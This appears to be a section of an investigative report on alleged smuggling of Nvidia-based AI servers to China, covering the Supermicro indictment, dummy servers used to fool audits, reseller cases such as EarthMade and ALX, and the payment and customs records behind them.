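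Supermicro disputes this account. In *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer* (Gerut, 2026), the company says that it voluntarily provided information, that it engaged with all of Singapore's requests, and that Megaspeed was never its customer. The last claim could be true even if Megaspeed used Supermicro servers, because another company may have bought them. Supermicro's customer list would then not include Megaspeed, and the police would need the file of the company that placed the order.

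Separately, the US government asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of sales to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). On 24 June BIS visited the company for a post-shipment verification, a check on servers after delivery. The ministry says this was how Singapore first learned that the Americans were interested in Megaspeed, four months into its own investigation. By then each government probably had information the other could have used.

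### What the sellers and Malaysia have disclosed

Neither Dell nor Supermicro appears to have explained in public how it checked Aperia or Luxuriate Your Life. Dell, Supermicro and Nvidia did not immediately respond to a request from Gao and Hawkins in March 2025, which came outside American business hours. Gao and Hawkins also wrote that Nvidia had reportedly asked Dell and Supermicro in 2024 to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had their servers. It is unclear whether Aperia was among those customers. If it was, a visit could have tested Aperia's statement directly, because any servers it had resold should have been missing.

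Malaysia's trade ministry opened its own investigation in the spring of 2025. It had not then confirmed that anyone had re-exported the chips to China, according to IntelliNews' *Singapore’s chip fraud scandal has global repercussions*. No later finding appears to be public, so the servers' final destination remains unproven, though many press reports describe the case as smuggling to China.

By July 2026, Wei faced 11 charges, eight for fraud and three for money laundering. Hess (2026) reported in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that he pleaded not guilty that month. Lim, Woon and Li had not entered pleas at the start of July, and Shi's case began only in November. If the cases go to trial, staff from Dell and Supermicro may have to describe what they asked these buyers and why they accepted the answers.

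## The Supermicro case: compliance holds, audits and dummy servers

In the Thai and Singapore cases, the people accused of deceiving server makers were outsiders, but in March 2026 US prosecutors accused a founder of Supermicro of helping to deceive his own company's compliance staff. If the prosecutors are right, people senior to the compliance staff supported the false papers in Supermicro's files that those staff had to check.

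The founder is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who sat on Supermicro's board and was its senior vice-president for business development. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they describe as a broker and "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The claims here about Liaw and Chang are still allegations, despite Sun's plea.

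### What the buyer bought and what went to China

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Neither Supermicro nor the three men had a licence to send them there.

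Press reports often confuse two figures from prosecutors. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. They have given a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. That figure counts only servers that Supermicro assembled in the United States. Prosecutors allege that the scheme sent "massive quantities" to China overall, but they have not publicly said how much of the other $2 billion worth went there.

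The number of servers is also uncertain. At $270,000 each, roughly the price in the Singapore case, $510 million would buy about 1,900 servers and $2.5 billion about 9,300. At $500,000, closer to the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, those sums would buy about 1,000 and 5,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers," which is probably too low even for $510 million.

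Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1 or its customers. Bloomberg identified the company as OBON, of Bangkok, and reported that US officials suspected servers had reached Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud group. Alibaba denied it. If Bloomberg is right about OBON, Supermicro did not generally need a licence to ship to the declared buyer, and its own staff would have decided whether to ship.

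### Purchase orders and end-user papers

Company-1 was already an important customer when most of the alleged diversion took place. From April to June 2024, the last quarter of Supermicro's 2024 financial year, it brought in about $99.7 million and was the company's eleventh most profitable customer worldwide, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. A year later, servers worth five times that amount went to China in a few weeks.

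Anyone with access to Supermicro's sales records could see this growth. BIS counts such growth as a red flag, but it published that advice only in mid-May 2025, around the end of the period in question. Honest buyers across Southeast Asia also had good reason to rush their orders that spring, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May.

The orders came with papers naming Company-1 as the end user. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents so that Supermicro would approve the allocations. Server makers had more orders for these chips than they could fill, so a large customer had to show why it should get a share. The compliance staff would have seen a single company as purchaser, consignee and end user, with no unexplained intermediary to ask about.

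Supermicro could best have tested this claim by finding out what Company-1 did with its computing power. A company with 5,000 eight-GPU servers has either an enormous workload of its own or a large rental business. Renting out every GPU around the clock at $2 an hour would bring in about $700 million a year. That income would appear in the company's audited accounts, and its tenants could confirm that they were using the machines. Supermicro could have asked the accounting firm and some of the tenants, without relying on papers that Company-1 supplied.

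Supermicro's staff do seem to have asked about Company-1's business. CRN quotes a passage of the indictment alleging that the defendants used encrypted messages to exchange draft answers to questions about the purchases, and that the drafts contained false information about Company-1's sales and operations. A compliance officer who received such an answer would have thought it came from the customer and could not have known that a colleague had helped to write it.

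### How the holds came off

As Company-1 bought more, the compliance team placed holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to have the holds removed. Prosecutors also say the defendants, knowing that the servers would go to China, pressured members of the team to authorise shipments.

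The staff had therefore noticed a problem and placed a hold, the strongest tool they had. A hold takes effect before the goods leave, while the seller still has the servers and can decide whether to ship them. In the Thai case, a similar hold ended with the seller refunding English. But English was a reseller who could only send emails and wait, while Liaw was a founder and director of the company whose staff had to decide.

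The public accounts leave out how many holds there were, how long they lasted and who lifted them. Supermicro's records should include this. If staff wrote down who released each shipment and on what evidence, an investigator could tell whether a hold ended because somebody answered a question or because somebody senior complained. A company could also keep anyone whose job is to sell from deciding when to release a shipment. Liaw ran business development, so he had an interest in the sales going ahead.

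Among other things, the compliance staff needed evidence of where Company-1 would put so many machines. Chang allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements suggesting that it had enough data-centre capacity. The staff could see a signed lease that gave an address and presumably named a landlord. To check it, they would have had to contact the landlord using details from a land register or the data centre's own website, because the contact details on a forged lease may lead back to the forger.

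Electricity would have been harder to fake. At 10 kilowatts each, 5,000 servers need 50 megawatts before cooling, five times the level at which BIS says a data centre deserves additional scrutiny. A site of that size needs a large grid connection, which takes years to arrange in many places, and the electricity company can confirm that it exists. But the buyer could have named a real data centre that had plenty of power, without ever having rented space there. Supermicro would then have needed the operator to confirm that the buyer was a tenant and how much power it was using.

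These checks are useful mainly because the alleged fleet was so large. Two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, which could go unnoticed on the electricity bill of an ordinary office building or laboratory.

### The audit of August 2025

In August 2025 Supermicro audited the servers that Company-1 was supposed to be storing. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. The Justice Department published photographs of some of them in a warehouse Company-1 had rented. The real servers had already gone to China, in some cases about three months earlier.

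Someone walking through the warehouse would have seen a large number of Supermicro servers, roughly as the order file suggested. But finding them in storage should have prompted questions, because AI servers lose value quickly as Nvidia releases faster chips, which gives buyers a strong reason to use them immediately. A company might store servers while it waits for data-centre space, as was common in 2025, but Company-1 had supposedly leased enough already. An auditor who compared the leases with what was in the warehouse could have asked why hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers were still there.

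A second problem concerned the auditors. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports a further allegation that one of the company's own auditors, who should have been on site for a separate inspection, was elsewhere "entertaining himself". It is unclear whether he was the "friendly" auditor, or whether he knew what he was missing. Either way, Supermicro could have had an audit on file that gave its compliance team very little information.

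Supermicro had enough access to audit Company-1, but that access is of little use if the people under suspicion can influence who conducts the audit and what the auditors see. The compliance team could have hired an outside firm, kept the date from the sales staff and waited until arrival to choose which machines to examine.

Switching the machines on would have exposed the fraud quickly, because a replica with no working parts cannot start. If every server in a warehouse were a replica, testing one would be enough. If half were replicas, an auditor who switched on 20 at random would have less than one chance in a million of picking only real ones. If only a tenth were replicas, that chance would rise to about 12 per cent, so the auditor would need a larger sample.

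An eight-GPU server is heavy and needs a stronger electrical supply than many warehouses have, so testing one on site can be difficult. But an auditor could pick a few servers, seal them and have them taken to a nearby data centre for testing. The cost would be trivial for a customer that had spent $2.5 billion.

Prosecutors do not explain where the thousands of replicas came from. If they were built with Supermicro's own cases, the company's sales of empty cases and spare parts might have offered another way to notice the scheme, because a customer that buys thousands of complete servers rarely needs thousands of extra cases.

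### Moving the labels before the government's visit

Some of the same dummy servers allegedly appeared again in December 2025, when a US Commerce Department officer came to carry out a post-shipment verification like the one BIS had done at Megaspeed that June.

Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas at the warehouse. They used a hair dryer, presumably to soften the glue, as they removed and applied labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the replicas. They then repacked the replicas in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and prosecutors released stills. Sun also made false statements to the officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

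The two men's care with the stickers suggests that they expected the officer to compare serial numbers with a list. Labels can be moved from one machine to another. If the defendants had removed the labels from the real servers before sending those servers to China, every number in the warehouse could have matched Supermicro's shipping records. Prosecutors do not explain why the same replicas needed new numbers in December, but the officer may have been looking for different servers from those in the August audit.

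A server also stores identifying numbers electronically. The management controller usually holds the machine's serial number, and each data-centre GPU has its own. An inspector can read these numbers only when the machine is on, and needs the original numbers to compare them with. The EAR do not require a server maker to record those originals.

The following table sets out how much each kind of inspection would demand of someone trying to fool it.

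| What the inspector does | What would be needed to fool the inspector | What the inspector would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Counts boxes | Enough boxes of the right kind | Whether there are servers inside |
| Compares serial-number labels with the seller's list | Original labels or good copies | Whether the labels belong to those machines |
| Opens machines chosen at random | Convincing parts inside nearly every case | Whether the parts work and are the ones sold |
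| Switches on machines chosen at random and reads their stored numbers | The servers themselves, or altered firmware in nearly every machine | Whether the servers will still be there next month |
| Collects readings from running servers for months | Real servers that stay in use, or false data | Who is using them, perhaps remotely |

The public accounts do not describe the inspection in detail, so the Commerce officer may have done more than compare labels. They also don't include whether the officer believed Sun. Prosecutors describe the replicas as "an attempt" to pass the inspection. Supermicro's chief executive went further in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026), writing that the schemes had deceived federal authorities as well as the company's compliance team.

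Even if the officer was deceived, the visit created evidence. Prosecutors could use Sun's statements to a federal officer and the pictures of him preparing for the inspection, much as they could use English's signed certificate in the Thai case. It is unclear who operated the cameras or when investigators obtained the recordings. The charges came about three months after the visit, so investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when the officer went to the warehouse.

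Timing limits what such visits can achieve. Company-1 allegedly sent servers on to China soon after receiving them, while Supermicro's audit took place in August and the government's inspection in December. An accurate audit in August would have come too late to recover the servers diverted in the spring, but it could have stopped later shipments to the same customer and would have given BIS a reason to look at the customer's earlier purchases.

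### Two investigations by the board

Supermicro is not a defendant, and it describes itself as a victim. Liang wrote that the three men's alleged conduct broke company policy and that Supermicro had cut ties with them and was cooperating with the government. The company also promoted its head of trade compliance, DeAnna Luna, to acting chief compliance officer.

The board had already investigated the company's exports once. In 2024 Supermicro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned, writing that it could no longer rely on what management told it. *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Susie Giordano, a new director, then led an inquiry with a law firm and a forensic accounting firm. She reviewed 11 export transactions that Ernst & Young had noted, to see whether they complied with the law when the goods shipped. According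 to Supermicro, she saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or had known that its products might be diverted. The review judged the compliance programme reasonable.

Prosecutors now date the start of the alleged conspiracy to about October 2023, and Company-1 was one of Supermicro's largest customers by the middle of 2024. But National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) explains that the export part of the review mostly concerned shipments that might have gone to Russia. It is unclear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, and a review of selected transactions cannot clear the rest of a company's sales.

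A larger sample might not have helped much if the reviewers relied on documents. Orders, certificates and leases that agree with one another will pass a review of the files even if they are false. To detect false records, the reviewers would have had to talk to landlords or look for the machines. They did find weaknesses in documentation, tracking, training and compliance safeguards, which at least suggested that Supermicro's files might not reliably show where its products had gone.

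After the indictment, two independent directors led a second investigation, again with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. Supermicro (2026) published the results on 20 August. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and those of a selection of other customers who bought restricted products. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion by the company. They also did not find that the company had directly sold controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". They concluded that the compliance staff had acted in good faith, with management's support.

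Liaw had left by then, so a finding about current senior management does not cover him. A finding about direct sales to known restricted parties would hold even if everything in the indictment were true, because Supermicro sold to a company in Southeast Asia that was not restricted. These findings help to answer whether Supermicro's present leaders were involved, but they are much less useful for working out how many of its servers went to China.

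In the same announcement, Supermicro disclosed that it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and had dismissed some of them, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It did not say how many, or connect any of them to Company-1. The inclusion of technical support is notable because its staff are well placed to notice when a server is away from its declared address. If some of them ignored what they saw, Supermicro's service records may be less reliable than they look, but if their breaches had nothing to do with exports, the dismissals are not evidence about those records.

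The board accepted all of the investigators' recommendations, some of which Supermicro had already carried out. The company has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether its auditors now switch machines on, confirm leases with landlords or report to someone outside the sales organisation. When Gerut wrote in May, Luna reported to the general counsel, who reported to Liang, while the findings of both the investigation and an internal compliance review were to go directly to the independent directors.

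David Rybicki, an outside defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, was more critical than the board. He said there had obviously been "serious compliance failures" if the allegations were right, and noted that the compliance staff had apparently not detected the scheme. Given the holds, however, the staff seem to have suspected the customer without establishing what was happening to the servers, which suggests they lacked either the authority to keep refusing or the independent evidence to justify it. Supermicro already had reason to take export controls seriously, since it had pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting servers and other equipment to Iran.

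### The criminal case up to December 2026

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). In June the court moved his trial to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents that mattered to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, has separately demanded documents about Supermicro's customers, including Company-1 (Fortune, 2026).

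These documents could show much more than prosecutors have disclosed. Emails about the holds might show the reasons Liaw gave for lifting them and whether anyone else supported him. They could also help him, for example if they showed compliance staff had approved the shipments on evidence he had no part in preparing. The charge of conspiring to break export controls carries up to 20 years in prison.

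Sun's guilty plea on 8 October was the first conviction in the case. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The first three match the charges announced in March, and the fourth appears to be new. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun's plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that his sentencing is set for September 2027. That is six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. Prosecutors often delay sentencing when they expect a defendant to testify, but there appear to be no reports that Sun has agreed to do so.

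The plea mainly strengthens the account of the dummy servers, because prosecutors identify Sun as the man in the warehouse pictures. It lends less support to the claims about holds, leases and the "friendly" auditor, which concern what Liaw and Chang did inside Supermicro. A jury may hear evidence on those claims in March.

### The charges in Taiwan

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought a separate case involving 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine accused include one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. The others include managers at Taiwanese firms. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) also reports nine accused, but the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight.

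Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The remaining 56 never left Taiwan. Supermicro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities.

AP identifies the Nvidia manager only by the family name Chang; he is not the Steven Chang in the American case. Prosecutors call him the "key figure" who authorised the release of the B300 chips, and they are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. In the Thai case, the chip maker also tried to verify the end user, and the order stopped. Here the person accused of releasing the chips worked for the chip maker. A second review protects against a dishonest employee at the server maker only if the reviewers are honest too.

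Some of the accused allegedly created fake websites and supplied false information to get around the restrictions, and some set up the Japanese company that received the eight servers. A compliance officer who looked the company up online might have found a website and a registration, which would satisfy two of the simpler checks BIS recommends, but a visit to its premises would have been a better test.

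According to the prosecutors' document, staff had to visit any customer that bought more than eight high-end servers. BIS sets no such number, so the threshold probably comes from Nvidia's or Supermicro's own policy. The Japanese company received exactly eight, the most it could have ordered without requiring a visit. This may be a coincidence, and the company may have bought the servers in more than one order. But anyone who knew the policy could have kept an order within the limit, and an employee of either firm might well have known it. If each server held eight GPUs, a new company with a website could have obtained 64 of Nvidia's most advanced chips without anyone from the seller seeing where it planned to run them.

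## Resellers accused of diverting what they bought

A server maker that sells through a reseller relies on the reseller to know the customer, screen the order and keep the records. In several American cases, prosecutors have accused the resellers themselves of sending machines to China. Unlike English, the reseller in the Thai case, who never received the servers he ordered, these resellers got their hardware, and much of it allegedly reached China.

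The people accused at EarthMade Computer, Bitworks, Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions are presumed innocent. The account of their conduct below is what prosecutors allege.

### EarthMade's order for 27 servers

Greg Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and officers arrested him two days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges of conspiring to break export law, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Each conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

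*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports the indictment's allegation that Lui and others used EarthMade to buy servers with controlled GPUs in 2023 and 2024. They allegedly shipped the servers to countries that included Malaysia and Singapore, where no licence was needed, and then on to China. They are also accused of giving the American manufacturers false documents about who would use the servers and where.

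The manufacturers therefore had more on file than they would for an ordinary domestic sale. Although the buyer was a company in California, they also had papers declaring a foreign destination and an end user who needed no licence. They could have checked those claims with the end user before releasing the servers.

In January 2024 Lui allegedly sent one manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, and arranged with someone else to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. That is about $281,000 per server, close to the prices in the Thai and Singapore cases. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. The true numbers would be lower if prosecutors valued the servers at what the Chinese buyers paid.

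A data centre with 1,070 such servers would need more than 10 megawatts, the level at which BIS now recommends additional scrutiny. The 27 servers would need only about 270 kilowatts. About 40 orders of that size would add up to $300 million. Lui allegedly deceived more than one manufacturer, so each may have seen only part of the total.

The packing list for the 27 servers accurately indicated that they contained GPUs that could not go to China without a licence. A carrier or customs officer who read it would have found nothing wrong, because the declared destination was Malaysia. The list may be more useful at a trial, as evidence that the people who arranged the shipment knew what was in the boxes.

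In March 2024, within about two months of the purchase order, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The manufacturer's file did not show this transfer. It is unclear why the person wrote the email or when American investigators obtained it. Re-exporting the servers probably broke no Malaysian rule at the time, so the official may have had no reason to act.

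An FBI official said Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, but the published account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. The Justice Department has not named the manufacturers. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that EarthMade's website offered many Supermicro-based servers and a single Dell model. Supermicro is therefore a plausible supplier, but the listings don't show who made these servers.

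### Bitworks and Janford Realtor

Prosecutors in Florida describe a chain with at least two American companies. Brian Raymond ran an Alabama electronics company, which press reports identify as Bitworks. He allegedly supplied Nvidia GPUs to Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford as a front that never took part in a real estate transaction.

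Prosecutors charged Raymond, Ho, Li and a fourth man, Jing Chen, in November 2025. They allege four exports through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two exports took 400 A100 GPUs to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten HPE supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

OODA Loop's *Four Americans Charged with Smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE Supercomputers to China* reports that Bitworks acquired the hardware legally and then sold it to Janford. This may overstate how much of the hardware Bitworks supplied, because the group also bought GPUs from other vendors, including a second American company not named in the indictment (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors also charged Raymond with only two export violations, but Ho with four, apparently one for each export.

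It is unclear whether HPE sold the ten machines directly to Bitworks or through a distributor, but either way HPE would probably have seen a domestic sale. Bitworks' sale to Janford was also domestic, so neither sale required a licence or an export filing. HPE would have learned Janford's name only if a firm further down the chain had registered the deal or handed over its sales records.

If Bitworks had given HPE its customer's real name, someone might well have asked why a Florida estate agency wanted ten supercomputers. But the Justice Department also describes fake contracts and falsified paperwork, so a reseller that took part in the scheme could have named a university or a hospital instead.

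Raymond's defence may depend on what he knew. If he believed that Janford would keep the machines in the United States, or export them lawfully, selling them to Janford was legal. Bitworks' invoices would probably look the same whether Janford had deceived him or he had joined the scheme.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran a much smaller supplier, ALX Solutions, from El Monte, California. American officers arrested them in August 2025 on a complaint that covers exports from October 2022 to July 2025. Freifeld reported for Reuters that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan.

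If the GPUs came in eight-GPU servers, there were about 25 servers, or two a month. Most data centres could easily house them, and each purchase would have been small for Supermicro. ALX also allegedly exported RTX 4090s, gaming cards that many shops sold to anyone who could pay.

The export records appear to differ from the declarations to Supermicro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and mentions none to Japan. These may not be all of ALX's shipments, but someone who compared the two sets of records could have asked what happened to the GPUs for the Japanese customers.

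The US government receives export filings when goods leave the country, so it had a way to spot this pattern without Supermicro's help. If ALX listed the freight companies as ultimate consignees, which forwarders cannot be, BIS could have checked the names against a list of forwarders and questioned the filings. If ALX invented a consignee instead, BIS would have had to find out whether that company existed.

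No one entered a plea at the first hearing. The judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a detention hearing for Yang. It is unclear what happened later in this case or the Janford case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers Janford and a Los Angeles case that it does not clearly identify. It mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a decision to exclude key evidence, but the only one it links to a particular defendant is Sun's plea in the Supermicro case.

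### What the payments showed

A buyer in China has to pay for a server, usually through a bank. A false end user is easy to invent, but it is harder to make that end user pay several million dollars, so payments are some of the best evidence in these cases.

| Case | Maker's record | Freight and export records | Bank records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthMade | A California buyer, with papers declaring a permitted foreign end user and destination | 27 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur; a later email about a buyer in China | More than $176 million from two companies in Malaysia |
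| Bitworks and Janford | Probably a domestic sale to Bitworks or its distributor | Exports through Malaysia and Thailand | More than $3.89 million from China |
| ALX Solutions | A California buyer, with declared end users in Singapore and Japan | At least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Payments from Hong Kong and China, but none from the supposed recipients |

The mismatch is clearest at ALX. The companies that supposedly received its goods never paid for them. Instead, ALX received $1 million from a company in China in January 2024 and was also paid by other firms in China and Hong Kong. Such an arrangement can be innocent, for example when a parent company pays for a subsidiary's equipment. Even then, the payments should have led to more questions, because Supermicro would generally have needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary.

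The payments to EarthMade are harder to interpret. It received the $176 million between January and October 2024, enough for about 625 servers at $281,000 each. Kovar calls the two Malaysian payers shipping companies, while *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* describes them only as companies involved in the shipments. Payments this large would be very odd from a shipping company, which normally earns a fee for moving goods and does not buy them. If the two were trading companies, the payments would look normal for servers going to Malaysia, and an investigator would need Malaysian bank records to find out who had paid them.

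In the Florida case, Janford paid Raymond's company nearly $2 million, according to a court filing reported in techyes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*. That is about half of the $3.89 million from China. Even the full $3.89 million looks too small to cover everything in the indictment. If the HPE machines were eight-GPU servers at about $270,000 each, they would have cost $2.7 million, leaving only $1.2 million for 400 A100s and 50 H200s. The group may have had other money, or may not have paid for everything, so the known transfers probably don't show the whole trade.

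American law also treats sending money into the country to promote an export offence as money laundering, even if the sender earned the money honestly. Ho faces a conspiracy charge and nine counts of money laundering, and Raymond faces seven counts of money laundering.

The maker normally sees the payment from the reseller's American account but not the transfers into that account. The reseller's bank can see a payment from Hong Kong, but it does not have the end-user papers and may not know that its customer sells controlled GPUs. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but a bank has little reason to suspect a payment for computer equipment unless it can compare the payer with the declared user. Apart from investigators, only the reseller is likely to have both the payment records and the end-user papers.

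### Why the reseller's file fails

Dell's and HPE's rights to inspect a partner's records are most useful when the partner has been careless. A reseller deceived by a customer will usually have that customer's emails, delivery address and bank details. Some of this information may be false, but an investigator can check it for inconsistencies. The reseller has no reason to hide it and may be keen to help.

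A dishonest reseller controls every step at which someone should notice a problem. It describes the customer, screens the order, decides whether a red flag justifies a hold, and keeps the file that a maker might later inspect. It can be punished under the five-year retention rule for destroying records, but it could keep false records for the full five years.

Giving the maker a copy of the reseller's customer records does not solve this. EarthMade and ALX allegedly named end users to their suppliers, but the maker's file would have matched the reseller's because the same people supplied the information for both. Bitworks' supplier may have had no end user's name at all, but a name from Bitworks would have been useful only if someone had checked it independently.

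Investigators got better evidence from the accused's private messages than from what they had written to suppliers. Officers who searched ALX's office seized Geng's and Yang's phones, which contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade the law. A maker conducting a routine audit can't obtain such messages, whereas investigators can get a warrant for them once they suspect someone.

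Freight records are more independent, because a carrier must know where to deliver the boxes. But carriers rarely open the boxes, and they rely on the shipper to describe the contents. The label on ALX's December 2024 shipment was allegedly false. Hao Global, a company near Houston, shipped H100s and H200s as "adapter modules" and "computer servers", according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Houston prosecutors also describe a warehouse where people replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. An inspector searching export filings for Nvidia products would probably have missed those boxes.

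Hao Global and its owner have pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The company exported or tried to export $160 million in chips. It had bought them from a supplier in North Carolina, whose records therefore listed an American customer. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

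### What a maker could have noticed

A seller checks a buyer's credit mainly to find out whether it will be paid, so it has much less reason to examine the accounts of a buyer that pays in advance, even a shell company ordering millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. For export control, an advance payment from a company with few assets ought to lead to more questions, because the money must have come from someone else. A maker could ask the reseller for proof of its customer's payment, including the account holder's name. The reseller could forge that proof, but the forgery would have to match the end-user papers, and with the customer's consent the maker could ask the customer's bank to confirm the payment.

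ALX's size and age were also clues. PC Gamer's *Alleged 3-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars* suggests that only three people were involved. The company was founded in 2022, shortly after the controls began. BIS had not yet issued its red flag about such new companies in 2023, but Supermicro could still have noticed that a tiny new reseller was buying some of the most sought-after chips in the world. Small firms do resell expensive servers legitimately, so this would have been a reason to investigate the sale but not enough to refuse it.

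It would be odd for a customer in Tokyo or Singapore to order from a few people in El Monte when both cities have local distributors.

EarthMade's alleged trade raises the same doubt on a larger scale, because the makers had their own sales channels in Malaysia. The GPU shortage could be an innocent explanation, since buyers in 2023 and 2024 ordered from anyone who had stock. Under a territorial limit like the one in Dell's reseller terms, the reseller would at least have to explain itself.

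The simplest check was to contact the declared end users directly. Makers that received end-user papers from EarthMade or ALX could have started with those. The chip maker tried contacting end users directly in the Thai case, but it is unclear whether any of these makers did.

HPE had less information if it knew only of a sale to Bitworks. It could have asked for the end user's name and offered to install the ten machines, which together would have drawn about 100 kilowatts if they were eight-GPU servers. The 400 A100s would have been harder to trace. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so some may have been second-hand, and no maker would have had a record of their resale.

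An American buyer can also have foreign owners. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Such deals are not necessarily illegal. A maker that records only an American name and address cannot tell these companies from other domestic customers.

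The licence rule of November 2026 would make EarthMade's alleged method harder to repeat, because BIS would normally see the declared end user before the servers left. But a reseller in California could try to use the exemption for companies with American headquarters by claiming the servers were for its own office in Kuala Lumpur. The rule also doesn't cover domestic sales, so Bitworks could still sell ten supercomputers to Janford without telling BIS.

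## What reporters found in tenders, customs data and company registers

Reporters look for diverted servers in records that are public or for sale, because they cannot subpoena a seller's files or seize a smuggler's phone. Chinese state bodies publish contracts they award, data firms sell customs entries, and companies must register their directors. The people who fill in these records often have no reason to lie. For example, a Chinese university that buys a server with a restricted chip breaks no Chinese law and may publish the purchase.

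### Restricted chips in Chinese tenders

Baptista, Potkin and Cherney (2024) read hundreds of tender documents for the Reuters article *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*. They found that 10 Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Supermicro, Dell and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Suppliers fulfilled the orders between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, after the United States widened its export controls on 17 November. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two universities, an earthquake agency and a state-run aviation research centre.

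The sellers were 11 little-known Chinese retailers. Reuters could not determine whether they had bought the servers before the rules changed in November. The new rules extended the restrictions to chips that Nvidia had been selling to China legally, so a retailer could have had them in stock without anyone breaking the law.

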